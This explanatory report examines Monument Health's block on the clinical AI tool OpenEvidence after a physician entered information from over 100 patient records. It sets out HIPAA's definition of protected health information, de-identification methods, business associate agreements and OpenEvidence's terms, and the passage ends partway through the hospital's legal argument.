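# Monument Health's block on the AI tool OpenEvidence after a physician entered patient records

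## What happened at Monument Health

OpenEvidence is a free, advertising-funded AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. On 6 November 2026, *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reported that Monument Health, a health system in South Dakota and Wyoming, had blocked the tool when it learned that a physician had put details from over 100 patient charts into it.

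American hospitals have legal duties about where their patients' information goes, and a doctor who types a case into an outside website may put the hospital in breach of them. Whether that happened at Monument Health depends on what the physician typed, whether it could identify anyone, and what contract, if any, the hospital had with the vendor. ICT&health supplied few of those details. The same thing could happen at almost any American hospital, since more than half of the country's physicians use OpenEvidence regularly, according to Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*

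### The reported events

Monument Health is based in Rapid City, South Dakota, where it runs Rapid City Hospital. It was expanding when the news came out. On 4 November, News Radio KOTA's *Monument Health Expands Into Wyoming with New Gillette Clinic* (2026) reported the opening of a clinic in eastern Wyoming. The next day, the Rapid City Journal's *Monument Health opens vascular hybrid OR in Rapid City* (2026) reported a new operating room for complex surgery on blood vessels.

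According to ICT&health, Monument Health blocked OpenEvidence after finding out that a physician's clinical use of the tool had involved information from more than 100 patient records. ICT&health, citing the US health and medicine news outlet STAT, reported that Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, faced objections after the restriction.

Blocking a website would normally fall to the chief information officer's department, which runs an organisation's computer systems, but ICT&health attributed the decision to Monument Health and not to Woodard personally. It did not name the objectors in that passage or give their reasons. They were probably doctors who had come to rely on the tool, but this is a guess.

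The date of the block is unknown, but it was no later than 6 November, the date of ICT&health's article. ICT&health wrote both that Monument had "blocked" access and that it had "restricted" access, so it is not certain that all staff lost the tool.

A more serious ambiguity concerns what the physician did. ICT&health wrote in its opening sentence that the physician had "entered information from more than 100 patient records into the platform". Two paragraphs later it wrote that the physician had used OpenEvidence to support clinical decisions "involving" information from those records. Only the first wording means that material from patients' records went to the company. A doctor who reads in a chart that a patient has kidney failure might ask OpenEvidence how kidney failure changes the dose of a drug. The dosing decision would involve information from the record, but even a hundred such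 questions would be ordinary reference work that disclosed nothing about any particular patient.

The first wording is probably accurate, because it came first and a hospital has little reason to block a reference tool because a doctor looked things up in it. But ICT&health was partly retelling another outlet's reporting, and a small paraphrasing error could have produced either version. STAT's article is the better source on this point.

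### Hospital records and the law that covers them

American hospitals keep patients' records in a software system called an electronic health record (EHR). Doctors use it to read a patient's history, medications, allergies and laboratory results, and to write notes. The hospital decides who gets a login and can usually check afterwards who opened which chart. It has much less control once information leaves the EHR. If a doctor copies a paragraph from a chart and pastes it into another browser window, the hospital can see from the EHR's log that the doctor opened the chart, but may not be able to see where the paragraph went.

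OpenEvidence is a clinical decision support tool, software that gives clinicians information to help them decide on diagnosis or treatment. Such tools existed long before the current generation of AI. One of them, the electronic reference work UpToDate, has since added a chatbot. In an announcement with NewYork-Presbyterian, a large New York hospital system, the company describes OpenEvidence as the most widely used "clinical decision support tool and medical search engine" among US clinicians. Some decision support tools run inside the EHR and take facts from the chart automatically. When a doctor signs up for OpenEvidence individually, the tool normally has no such link and receives only what the doctor enters.

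The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US law on patient information, and its rules govern how health providers and their contractors handle it. An organisation or person that HIPAA binds directly is called a covered entity. This can be a provider, a health plan, or a clearinghouse, which converts billing data from one format to another.

HIPAA protection therefore depends on who holds the information as well as what the information is. The Miami Herald gave an example in an article about Emmie, a chatbot for patients. HIPAA protects what patients tell Emmie because it works inside their medical records. It usually doesn't protect symptoms that someone types into a general-purpose chatbot at home, because the company behind that chatbot is neither a covered entity nor a contractor for one.

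As a provider, Monument Health is a covered entity under HIPAA and is responsible for what its workforce does with patient information. HIPAA defines that workforce as its employees and others who work under its direct control. ICT&health mentioned only "a physician", without saying whether Monument employed them. Many doctors in American hospitals are employees, and Monument would be responsible for an employee's entries. Others run their own practices and treat some patients at the hospital. Such a doctor may be a covered entity in their own right, which would complicate the question of what duties the doctor and Monument each had to the patients.

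### From the doctor's keyboard to the answer

Suppose a doctor wants to know which blood thinner is safest for a 74-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys. The doctor signs in to OpenEvidence on a hospital computer or a phone. The homepage, pictured in Hughes's *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026), has a search bar for medical questions and buttons for researching a topic, planning a diagnostic workup, and writing a prior authorisation letter, which asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.

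A doctor using OpenEvidence can type a general question of a dozen words or paste in a paragraph from the patient's chart. Pasting takes less effort and gives the tool more information, but the paragraph may include the patient's name, record number or dates of treatment. Lohr writes that physicians can enter a patient's characteristics and symptoms and ask for possible explanations, and that they are told to leave out anything that identifies the person. It is up to the doctor to follow that instruction.

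When the doctor presses enter, the text travels over the internet from the hospital to OpenEvidence's servers. Those servers run on Google Cloud, according to *OpenEvidence* (Paragi, 2026), a personal assessment of the tool for clinicians and trainees in Louisiana. This step matters most for privacy because, if the pasted text identified the patient, the vendor now holds that information, even if no employee ever reads it.

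A central "conductor" model on the servers then identifies what the doctor is asking and sends the question to the most relevant specialist model, according to Paragi. The company says it has more than 160 specialist models. The question about blood thinners would presumably go to one for heart disease.

OpenEvidence then searches the literature using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the question, and a language model writes the answer. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* similarly describes the method as generation with extra context from relevant sources. Paragi puts the collection at 35 million publications. It includes the full text of *The New England Journal of Medicine* back to 1990, *JAMA* and its 11 specialty journals, the cancer treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and Cochrane's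 systematic reviews.

Published research often doesn't answer a doctor's question. In those cases, OpenEvidence can query Alexandria, Atropos Health's repository of more than 10 million observational studies drawn from EHR and insurance claims data. Atropos analysed about 3,000 complex questions from physicians and found that a search of the published literature answered about 44% of them, while Alexandria provided usable answers to another 50%. Paragi points out that these are Atropos's figures for its own product.

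The patient's age of 74 and failing kidneys help a search of this kind find the right trial of blood thinners, but a name or record number does not. A physician who pasted whole notes into OpenEvidence would therefore have saved the work of removing identifying details, without getting better evidence.

The doctor gets a written answer within seconds, with links to the papers it is based on. Lohr reports that for a diagnostic question, the app gives the most likely diagnoses, then a separate list of those a doctor should be most careful not to miss. According to Paragi, the system rejects any answer it cannot link to a source. Paragi also warns that a citation may not support the sentence it follows, so the doctor still has to open the paper.

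Doctors sometimes ask the app follow-up questions. Ben Long, a physician in Corinth, Mississippi, told Lohr that he had moved from factual queries to treating it as "a consultant, a thought partner". To support a dialogue like that, the service must keep the earlier messages at least until the conversation ends, and online services commonly keep them much longer, in the user's history or in their own logs. Lohr does not say how long OpenEvidence's free app keeps them.

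Whether the vendor stores entries matters in practice for Monument Health, because a block prevents new entries but does not remove any old ones the vendor has kept.

When a hospital builds OpenEvidence into its EHR, the tool can use far more than a typed question. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system that has done this, the platform links the medical literature with the patient's history, including other illnesses, earlier procedures, medications, allergies and laboratory data, according to Pennic (2026), in *Cedars-Sinai Deploys OpenEvidence Enterprise Platform to Drive Precision Clinical Decision Support*.

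Even without such a link, the question box is no longer the only place where patient information can enter. Paragi lists several functions that the company has added since the middle of 2025:

| Function | Date of launch | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConsult | July 2025 | Compares hundreds of studies to answer one complex question |
| Visits | August 2025 | Transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note |
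| Doctor Dialer | February 2026 | Handles calls, messages, faxes and voicemail with patients |
| Coding Intelligence | March 2026 | Suggests billing codes while the doctor writes the note |
| Tandem integration | April 2026 | Prepares and submits requests for insurers' approval |

Most of these need far more information about the patient than a question does. A transcript of a consultation contains whatever the patient said aloud, and a request to an insurer has to identify the patient. ICT&health's reference to clinical decisions suggests that the Monument physician was asking questions. But a doctor could also pass 100 patients by using the transcription function for a few weeks, and the privacy problem would then be quite different.

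### Free accounts, paid for by advertisers

Doctors can use OpenEvidence without their hospital buying it. The company offers the app free to US health professionals once it verifies their National Provider Identifier, a number the federal government issues to clinicians. "We treated physicians like consumers," its founder and chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Lohr. STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. 'We're not crazy monsters'* likewise attributes the company's growth to going directly to clinicians and avoiding the usual hospital procurement process.

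Procurement is slow, but it is when a hospital's technology, legal and privacy staff examine a product. When doctors sign up individually, those staff may not examine it until it has been in use for years, if ever. Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, learned that a third of its 9,000 doctors regularly used OpenEvidence only when its executives met the company's leaders in 2025. Journalists often call this "shadow AI". A plainer term is unapproved use, which means that staff do their work with a tool their organisation has not reviewed or authorised.

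ICT&health's account does not quite justify putting the Monument physician in that category. The physician could access OpenEvidence until Monument blocked it, which may mean that Monument had approved the tool, that it had tolerated it, or that nobody had considered the matter.

By contrast, clinicians at the University of Texas Medical Branch have been able to open OpenEvidence from within the EHR since March 2026, as UTMB (2026) announced that September. They sign in with their hospital credentials instead of creating a separate account. Under that arrangement, the hospital has at least chosen the tool and controls who can log in.

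Advertising pays for the free version of OpenEvidence, whose website says it shows "a limited number of controlled advertisements." Lohr reports that many of the ads come from drug companies and that they appear during the five seconds or so a doctor waits for an answer. The company told Lohr that it shows ads on only 5% of questions. Investors nevertheless valued the business at $12 billion in January 2026, up from $3.5 billion the previous July. Paragi puts the $12 billion valuation at about 120 times annual recurring revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $100 million a year. STAT reported that the company was facing questions about how much longer advertising could support its growth.

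A hospital might worry about patient information going to OpenEvidence partly because a company funded by advertising may have a commercial interest in what its users type. OpenEvidence states that its answer and advertising systems are "fully unconnected" and that advertisers cannot influence the answers. Its advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, also lists contextual advertising as an accepted format, which ordinarily means adverts that match the subject a person is reading about. The two statements can both be true, for instance if the company matches adverts to a doctor's specialty and ignores the question, but the company does not explain in the policy how it matches them. None of this is evidence that advertisers received anything from Monument's records.

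### What is still unknown

The facts that would show how serious the incident was are mostly missing from ICT&health's account. STAT's article may supply some of them, and Monument Health may have told patients or regulators more than it told the press. On the published account, these points remain open:

- What the physician entered. "Information from" a record could mean one laboratory value or a complete clinical note. The period is unknown too, and a hundred records in a week would suggest a different habit from a hundred in two years.
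- Whether the entries included names, dates of birth, record numbers or anything else that pointed to a particular person. Both of ICT&health's wordings are compatible with either answer.
- How Monument Health discovered the use. The figure of more than 100 suggests that somebody counted, perhaps from network logs, from the physician's account history or from the physician's own recollection.
- Whether Monument had an institutional agreement with OpenEvidence, meaning a contract that the hospital itself had signed. Hospitals whose staff use the tool do not always have one. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, a notice to that system's own staff, records that MaineHealth tried to negotiate a contract and had not reached acceptable terms. That is no evidence about Monument's position.
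- Whether Monument told the patients whose records the physician had used.
- Whether the physician faced discipline, and whether Monument had given its doctors any instructions about OpenEvidence beforehand. A doctor who ignored a clear rule is in a different position from one who never received any.
- Whether the block still stands. On 3 December 2026, less than four weeks after ICT&health's article, OpenEvidence offered every US health system free integration with its EHR. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, reports that the offer carries no licence or integration fees and includes support for a contract with the institution. That gives Monument a possible way to restore access on its own terms, if it wants one.

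## When a medical question identifies a patient

HIPAA's privacy rules apply only to protected health information (PHI), which roughly means health information that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. A doctor can describe a case to OpenEvidence without including PHI, but adding a single date can make the same description count as PHI.

### How the regulation defines PHI

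The exact wording is in eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. The definition has three layers.

Health information, the broadest category, is any information, spoken or recorded in any form, that a provider, insurer, employer or similar body creates or receives and that relates to a person's physical or mental health, the care they get, or payment for that care. It is individually identifiable if it identifies the person or gives a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone could use it to identify them. Protected health information (PHI) is individually identifiable health information in any medium, except students' education records, certain records of students' medical treatment, a covered entity's employment records about its own staff, and information about people who died more than 50 years ago. A patient's hospital chart would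 rarely fall under any of these exceptions.

PHI therefore has to relate to someone's health or care and be traceable to that person. HHS, the federal health department, gives examples in its guidance on de-identification. A laboratory report is PHI because it has a patient's name or other identifying details next to the results. A phone book isn't PHI because it contains nothing about health. A health plan's report that the average age of its members is 45 isn't PHI either, because nobody could identify a member from that figure. But a person's name together with the fact that a certain clinic treated them is PHI, even without a diagnosis.

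"How long should antibiotics for pneumonia last?" is not PHI, because it isn't about anyone in particular, whatever prompted the doctor to ask it.

eCFR also defines a disclosure, as the release or transfer of information "in any manner" outside the organisation that holds it. A doctor who sends PHI to OpenEvidence has therefore disclosed it. Whether the hospital may make that disclosure depends largely on its contract with the company.

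### Removing the 18 identifiers

Doctors often need to ask about a real patient, and a question that leaves out the patient's age and other illnesses may get a useless answer. HIPAA allows for this through de-identification, which means removing enough identifying details that the law no longer applies. eCFR's *§ 164.514 Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two ways to do this, and a covered entity may treat patient information as non-identifiable only if it meets the conditions of one of them.

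HHS calls the first method Safe Harbor. It is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier, which the hospital must remove whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, including towns, counties and most ZIP codes
- all parts of dates except the year, where the date relates directly to the patient (birth, admission, discharge or death, for example), and any age over 89
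- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- identifiers and serial numbers of vehicles and of devices
- web addresses and IP addresses, which are the numbers that identify computers on the internet
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and similar images
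- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

HHS interprets the list of identifiers strictly. A patient's initials count, as do the last four digits of a Social Security number and the date of a blood test. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Seventeen areas were too small in the 2000 census, including four (821, 823, 830 and 831) in Wyoming, one of the two states where Monument Health operates. HHS tells hospitals to check the list of small areas against newer census data.

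Removing all 18 identifiers is not enough if the hospital has "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. HHS takes this to mean clear and direct knowledge. One of its examples is a record that gives a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. A reader could identify that patient with almost any other detail, such as age or state of residence. Another example is a patient who had an unusually large multiple birth that the hospital knows the press covered.

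A hospital does not have actual knowledge just because it has heard of studies that re-identified patients. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be simple to use, and it does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. That position was easier to defend when re-identifying patients required a specialist. A language model that can search the web may now be able to do some of that work, and the estimates HHS cites of how easily basic facts single people out date from 2002 to 2007. Under HHS's guidance, though, the hospital would still have to know that OpenEvidence in particular could identify the patients. Nothing in ICT&health's account suggests that OpenEvidence has tried to.

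### Getting an expert's opinion

The second method, expert determination, lets a hospital keep some of the 18 identifiers if an expert in the relevant statistical methods finds that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. Under the eCFR text, the expert must consider whether the expected recipient could identify the patient by combining the information with other reasonably available sources, and must document the analysis. HHS doesn't require the expert to have a particular academic degree, and it sets no numerical limit for "very small".

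Experts usually ask whether somebody could link the record to a source that contains names, such as a voter roll. HHS estimates that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of US residents, or one in 2,500. With the full date of birth and all five digits of the ZIP code, the same three facts single out more than half.

If the risk is too high, the expert can make the details less precise, for example by replacing exact ages with five-year bands. One common target is k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least *k* people on the facts a recipient could use to identify them. If *k* is 10, a record that gives an age band, a sex and a region must fit at least 10 people. HHS does not prescribe a value for *k*.

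A physician working alone with a patient waiting can't commission a statistical analysis and would realistically have to use the checklist. The statistical method makes more sense for a hospital that wants to approve a fixed process, such as software that strips identifiers from every note before it leaves the hospital's systems.

### One case in four versions

Suppose a 62-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis comes into hospital with pneumonia. She takes methotrexate, a drug that controls her arthritis by damping down her immune system, and her doctor wonders whether to stop it until the infection clears. The patient is invented. The doctor could put the question to OpenEvidence in any of these ways:

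| What the doctor enters | Is it PHI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "Should patients with pneumonia stop taking methotrexate?" | No | It isn't about an individual |
| "62-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, on methotrexate. Three days of fever and cough, now pneumonia. Stop the methotrexate?" | Normally not | It contains none of the 18 identifiers |
| The same, plus "Admitted 14 October, lives in Wall, South Dakota" | Yes | The admission date or the town; either is enough |
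| Her whole admission note, pasted in | Yes | Her name, record number and date of birth, among others |

The second version is the most useful to a doctor because it contains only the medical facts that affect the answer. But it would be PHI if the patient were 93, since ages over 89 are on the list. The doctor would have to write "90 or older" instead. It would also be PHI if the doctor knew that something in the description made her recognisable.

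The third version counts as PHI because, under Safe Harbor, one listed identifier is enough to keep the information covered by the law. Wall has fewer than a thousand people, so a neighbour could probably guess who the woman was, but an employee of a software company probably could not. The employee's inability to identify her would matter only if an expert had assessed the risk.

The regulation also has a separate category of PHI for information of this sort, the limited data set, which may include towns and dates but not names or record numbers. A hospital may share one only after the recipient agrees to restrictions on its use, and only for research, public health or health care operations (roughly, running the organisation), which do not include advice on treating one patient.

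The mistake in the third version is also easy to avoid. The doctor could leave out the town and write "third day in hospital" instead of "admitted 14 October" without losing any medically useful information. Even that is not completely safe, because the company's servers can record when the question arrived, and somebody could count back to the admission date. HHS wrote its guidance mainly for data sets that a hospital prepares and hands over, and the guidance does not cover questions that a doctor types while the patient is still on the ward. On the strictest reading, a doctor could hardly ask about any current inpatient. That reading seems unlikely, but a cautious privacy officer might want a lawyer's opinion.

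In the fourth version, the woman's name, date of birth and record number are at the top of the note. Further down, the note gives her daughter's phone number and mentions that the patient ran the town's only pharmacy until last year. If the doctor deletes the top line, the note is still PHI, because the list of identifiers includes relatives' phone numbers and anyone in Wall could identify the patient from the remark about the pharmacy.

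### A rare disease in a thinly populated state

Some descriptions identify a patient without a name, date or town. Fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a genetic disease in which muscles and tendons gradually turn to bone, affects roughly one person in a million. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people, so at that rate it would have one patient or none. A question about "a 30-year-old man in Wyoming" with the disease would very probably describe the only man in the state who has it. California has about 39 million people, so it would have around 40 patients, and age and sex would narrow down which one the question described.

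The checklist does not name any of the facts in the Wyoming question: the patient's state, sex, diagnosis and age, which is below 90. The question could still be PHI because the checklist's last item covers any unique identifying characteristic, or because the doctor knows that the description points to one man.

According to HHS, identifying the only person who fits a description also requires a source that contains the person's name and a way to connect that source to the description. For a patient with a rare disease, a newspaper article about a fundraiser for his treatment would provide both. If the patient had told nobody outside his family and his clinic about the disease, it would be harder to say that a stranger could identify him. A doctor can't easily know which is the case, so it is safer to treat the description as PHI.

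Even if the doctor left out the word "Wyoming," OpenEvidence could make a good guess at the patient's state from the doctor's account. The company verifies each doctor's National Provider Identifier, and the public register of those numbers lists practice addresses. HHS does not generally require hospitals to remove doctors' names from de-identified data, but it tells them to consider whether any name remaining in the data could identify the patient. With a disease this rare, the doctor would do better to ask about the disease in general, without describing the patient.

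### Why deleting names is not enough

Doctors write clinical notes as free text, in ordinary sentences instead of labelled boxes. A date of birth may appear anywhere in a note, in any wording, so it is harder to find and remove than in a form. HHS still requires a hospital to remove a listed identifier wherever it occurs, provided that it is recognisable as one.

That proviso matters because some text is ambiguous. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. In another example, a new patient's notes contain the words "Newark, NJ" with no explanation. The words might refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor's office or the site of a car accident, and HHS allows the hospital to leave them in. But if a note mentions that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, the hospital must remove that detail.

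HHS also warns that the detail in a doctor's account of a patient's history and way of life may make the patient easy to identify. A search for names would miss a phrase such as "ran the town's only pharmacy". It would also miss a date of birth, which is enough to single out most Americans when combined with sex and a five-digit ZIP code, according to the estimate above.

Hospitals can use software to find and remove identifiers, but any such program will miss some. Small error rates add up quickly over many notes. Suppose that each note contains 10 identifiers, so that 100 notes contain 1,000, and that the program is equally likely to miss any of them. The miss rates here are chosen for illustration and do not describe a particular product:

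| Identifiers the program misses | Identifiers left in 100 notes | Notes with at least one left | Chance that all 100 notes are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | about 40 | practically zero |
| 1% | 10 | about 10 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 | 37% |

If each note contains 10 identifiers, a program that finds 99% of identifiers would still miss at least one in about one note in ten, because its chance of finding all 10 is about 0.90 (0.99 multiplied by itself 10 times).

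Real errors would be less evenly spread. A program might remove every identifier from most notes but miss the record number in every note that used an unusual template. The missed identifiers would then be concentrated in fewer notes, so more patients would be fully protected. A leftover admission date exposes a patient much less than a leftover name, but a note containing either fails Safe Harbor.

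A busy doctor removing identifying details from a note by hand is likely to delete the patient's name but overlook a daughter's phone number, because people skim text they wrote themselves. Typing a new question with only the relevant medical facts is usually safer than pasting a note and trying to clean it.

### What the Monument Health physician may have entered

ICT&health's phrase "information from more than 100 patient records" fits any of the last three versions of the methotrexate question. It could describe a physician who typed an age, a sex and a list of symptoms for each of 100 patients, which might include no PHI, or one who pasted in 100 admission notes, which would almost certainly include PHI about every patient.

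ICT&health also wrote that the use of OpenEvidence at Monument had raised concerns about "sensitive patient information". This does not settle the question, because "sensitive" is not the legal test. Hospitals sometimes use the word for more than PHI, as in MaineHealth's notice to staff, which refers to "PHI or other sensitive data".

The block is weak evidence that the entries included protected health information. A hospital would be more likely to block a popular tool after finding names and record numbers than after finding anonymous case descriptions. But it might also block the tool before examining the entries, or decide after finding 100 anonymous descriptions that a worse mistake could easily happen.

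Somebody also seems to have matched the physician's entries to particular records, or there would be no figure of more than 100. Monument, unlike an outsider, could probably match even a bare age and list of symptoms to the right patient, because it has the charts and can see which ones the physician opened and when. The regulation allows a hospital to put a code on de-identified records so that it can find the patients again, as long as the code is not derived from patient information and the hospital does not disclose the re-identification method. Monument's ability to trace an entry therefore does not make the entry PHI.

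The physician may also have included identifying details in only some entries. If they tried to follow OpenEvidence's advice to leave such details out, but mistakenly included them in an average of one entry per 100, the chance of at least one slip over 100 entries would be about 63%. At one slip in 20, it would be more than 99%. A fairly careful doctor could therefore have disclosed PHI about a handful of patients.

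To find out whether the entries identified patients, Monument would need the text the physician entered, either from the physician's account history or from OpenEvidence. Someone would then have to check each entry for any of the 18 identifiers and for descriptions that could point to only one person. The number of patients whose PHI went to the company could be anywhere from zero to more than 100, and it affects what the hospital has to do next.

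## Who can agree to a vendor's handling of patient records

If the Monument Health physician did send PHI to OpenEvidence, the hospital's position depends largely on whether anyone had made a valid contract with the company to protect that information. HIPAA lets a provider share PHI with an outside contractor only under a written agreement that includes certain terms. OpenEvidence offers users of its free app such an agreement, which doctors accept by using the service. At least one health system, MaineHealth, has told staff that this kind of agreement does not cover its patients' information.

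### Business associates and their contracts

HIPAA's term for such a contractor is a business associate. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) defines this as a person or organisation, outside the covered entity's workforce, whose work for the covered entity involves access to PHI. Examples include billing companies and firms that transcribe doctors' dictation. A staff nurse sees just as much PHI but is not a business associate, because they belong to the workforce.

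A business associate's own suppliers fall under the same rules if they receive PHI. OpenEvidence's *Security and Compliance* page lists both Google Cloud and Vercel as hosting companies. If OpenEvidence handles PHI for a hospital, it needs a matching agreement with any hosting company that stores or transmits that PHI.

A company becomes a business associate through the work it does, even if it hasn't signed the business associate agreement (BAA) that it should have. Under section 164.502(e) of the HIPAA regulations, a covered entity may disclose PHI to a business associate if it "obtains satisfactory assurance" that the business associate will safeguard the information, and it must get that assurance in writing. UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, quotes this section in its terms for outside companies.

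Section 164.504(e) governs the contents of the contract. HHS lists ten requirements. The contract must set out what the vendor may do with PHI and let the hospital end the arrangement if the vendor violates an important term. It must also oblige the vendor to:

- use and disclose PHI only as the contract allows or the law requires
- protect the information, including under HIPAA's security rules for electronic records
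- report any use or disclosure that the contract does not allow, including breaches
- help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records, or ask who has received them
- follow HIPAA's privacy rules whenever it carries out one of the hospital's own duties under them
- open its relevant practices and records to HHS
- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible
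- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions

With its own BAA, a hospital in Monument's position could require OpenEvidence to report a leak. It could also end the contract and require the company to return or destroy the physician's entries where feasible. Without a BAA, it would have to ask the company to report the leak and return or destroy the entries voluntarily.

HHS offers sample BAA wording that hospitals are free to change, and it warns that the sample alone may not make a binding contract under state law. HIPAA sets the required contents of a BAA, but whether two parties have made one depends on state contract law. Most of the difficulty with OpenEvidence's agreement is over whether a contract was formed.

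### Why permission to treat a patient is not enough

Doctors often share patient information without signing contracts. A doctor can phone a kidney specialist at another hospital, give the patient's name and read out the laboratory results. HIPAA permits disclosures for treatment without the patient's written authorisation, and under section 164.502(e) they don't require a business associate agreement (BAA) when the recipient is another health care provider.

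The exemption depends on who receives the information as well as on the purpose, which a doctor could easily overlook when pasting the same facts into OpenEvidence to help treat the patient. The kidney specialist is a provider, with a professional duty of confidentiality and usually HIPAA duties too. A software company is not a provider, and OpenEvidence states in its terms of use that it is not one and does not give medical advice, so it could hardly rely on an exemption for providers.

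One could argue that the rules on business associates do not apply to OpenEvidence if the hospital never engaged it, because the app is then not working on the hospital's behalf and is more like a library the doctor consults. This argument fits questions that contain no PHI, which HIPAA does not restrict anyway. It is much weaker once the doctor has entered PHI, because a company that is not the hospital's business associate is then an outsider that holds information about the hospital's patients and has no contractual duty to the hospital. A lawyer could still argue that the treatment permission alone covers the disclosure, but that argument would be awkward for OpenEvidence, which offers a BAA and so accepts that it can be a business associate.

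### How OpenEvidence came to accept PHI

OpenEvidence's March 2024 terms for its application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send it questions automatically, prohibited customers from processing any PHI through the API (OpenEvidence, 2024). Customers were responsible for keeping PHI out of their questions. Separate terms cover clinicians who use the website or the app. If the company has kept the ban, a hospital's programmers could not send PHI through the standard API, although a doctor at the same hospital could accept a BAA by opening the free app.

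The policy for clinicians changed on 25 April 2025, when OpenEvidence (2025) announced that it fully complied with HIPAA and that US covered entities could now enter protected health information. It said it would handle this information under its business associate agreement, and that all users would be responsible for making sure that what they entered was lawful.

OpenEvidence wrote under the announcement's headline that "health care professionals" using the tool could securely upload PHI, but in the body it referred to covered entities. Most health care professionals who work in hospitals are not covered entities, but a busy doctor who read only the top of the page would reasonably have felt included.

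Eleven days later, OpenEvidence (2025) issued updated terms of use, dated 6 May. Anyone who uses the service, registered or not, agrees to them. The user cannot negotiate the terms and may not even have to tick a box, so this is a rather weak form of click-through agreement. The BAA is a separate document, but the terms incorporate it by reference, so it becomes part of them even if the user never opens it. Levy Library's *Introduction to OpenEvidence*, a guide for the Mount Sinai community in New York, likewise explains that OpenEvidence assumes agreement as soon as a person starts using the tool.

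The sentence that introduces the BAA applies "if you are a 'Covered Entity'" and choose to transmit PHI. An employed hospital doctor is not a covered entity, so on a literal reading OpenEvidence does not offer that doctor a BAA.

Elsewhere in the terms, OpenEvidence recommends that users remove identifying details, such as names, insurance numbers and photographs of tattoos, before they submit anything. A user who includes PHI anyway confirms that they have all necessary consents from the patient, "your employer, or other relevant parties". The patient's consent may not add much, because HIPAA does not normally require it when a provider shares PHI with a business associate for treatment. The reference to the employer is more important, because OpenEvidence evidently expected that some users would need their organisation's consent. Under these terms, a doctor who pastes in an admission note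 without asking anyone falsely confirms that they have the necessary consents.

The terms also put most of the financial risk on the user. The doctor alone is responsible for claims arising from a failure to remove identifying details or get consent, and agrees to cover OpenEvidence's costs if someone sues over the doctor's use of the service. OpenEvidence limits its own total liability to $100. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and a hospital that never accepted the terms would argue that they do not bind it, which would be harder for the doctor to argue.

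OpenEvidence reserves the right to change its terms at any time, so the version that applies to an entry depends on when the doctor made the entry. The dates of the Monument physician's entries are unknown. Any entries made before 25 April 2025 would have gone to OpenEvidence before it announced that it accepted PHI.

### What vendors may do with the information

Hospitals have commercial as well as legal reasons to read a vendor's terms closely. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenEvidence may sell "non personal information and customer usage data" for any purpose. Some of this data comes from users' questions, and the company may sell it to "Licensed Third Parties". The stated purpose of these licences is to provide information on users who might want similar products.

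OpenEvidence describes non-personal data as data in a form that does not permit "any direct association with any specific individual", which is looser than HIPAA's standard for de-identification. A question that gives a patient's town and admission date but not her name might fit this description, yet it would still be PHI. OpenEvidence also promises not to disclose its users' personal information to the buyers, but that promise covers the doctors who use the tool, not their patients.

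This does not mean that the company may sell PHI. The same terms commit it to handling PHI according to its BAA, and a business associate may use PHI only as its contract or the law allows. HIPAA no longer applies to PHI once it is de-identified, so a vendor with permission to de-identify it can remove the identifiers and use the remaining data for its own business. HHS advises the parties to specify whether the vendor has that permission, and suggests that they may also want to agree on the method and on what the vendor may do with the resulting data. OpenEvidence's terms of use leave the question of permission to the BAA, and it is one of the first things a hospital's lawyer should look for there.

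Two published agreements differ widely on who can agree to a vendor's handling of patient records. Doximity, an online network for doctors that competes with OpenEvidence, has a click-through business associate agreement (BAA) for individual clinicians. The University of Houston's *Business Associate Agreement* (2024) is a form that its lawyers drafted for the university's vendors.

| | Doximity's click-through BAA | University of Houston's form |
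|---|---|---|
| Who agrees on the provider's side | The clinician, by registering as a member | The university |
| Use of the data | The vendor may de-identify PHI and commercialise the result for any lawful purpose | The vendor's licence to use PHI is solely for its services to the university |
| Report of an improper disclosure | Required, without a specific deadline in the contract | Within 48 hours, then in writing within five business days |
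| PHI when the contract ends | The vendor may keep a copy, under continued protection | The vendor returns or destroys it within 30 days, if feasible |
| Cost of a breach | The liability limits in the vendor's general terms apply | The vendor reimburses the university, including for notifying patients |

Neither document is evidence of what OpenEvidence's BAA contains. Doximity and the university each wrote terms to suit themselves, and a negotiated contract would probably fall somewhere between the two. But an individual doctor who accepts a click-through agreement gets the vendor's terms, and cannot bargain over the sale of de-identified data or the 48-hour term.

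### The hospital's argument

A hospital that finds a staff doctor has entered PHI into OpenEvidence under the free app's terms can argue as follows:

1. When OpenEvidence receives PHI to help with the care of the hospital's patients, it acts as a business associate.
2. A covered entity must obtain a business associate's written assurance before disclosing PHI to it.
3. The hospital is the covered entity. A doctor it employs is a member of its workforce.
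4. An ordinary staff doctor has no authority to make contracts for the hospital.
5. The doctor's acceptance of the terms therefore does not give the hospital the assurance it needs, and the disclosure is unauthorised.

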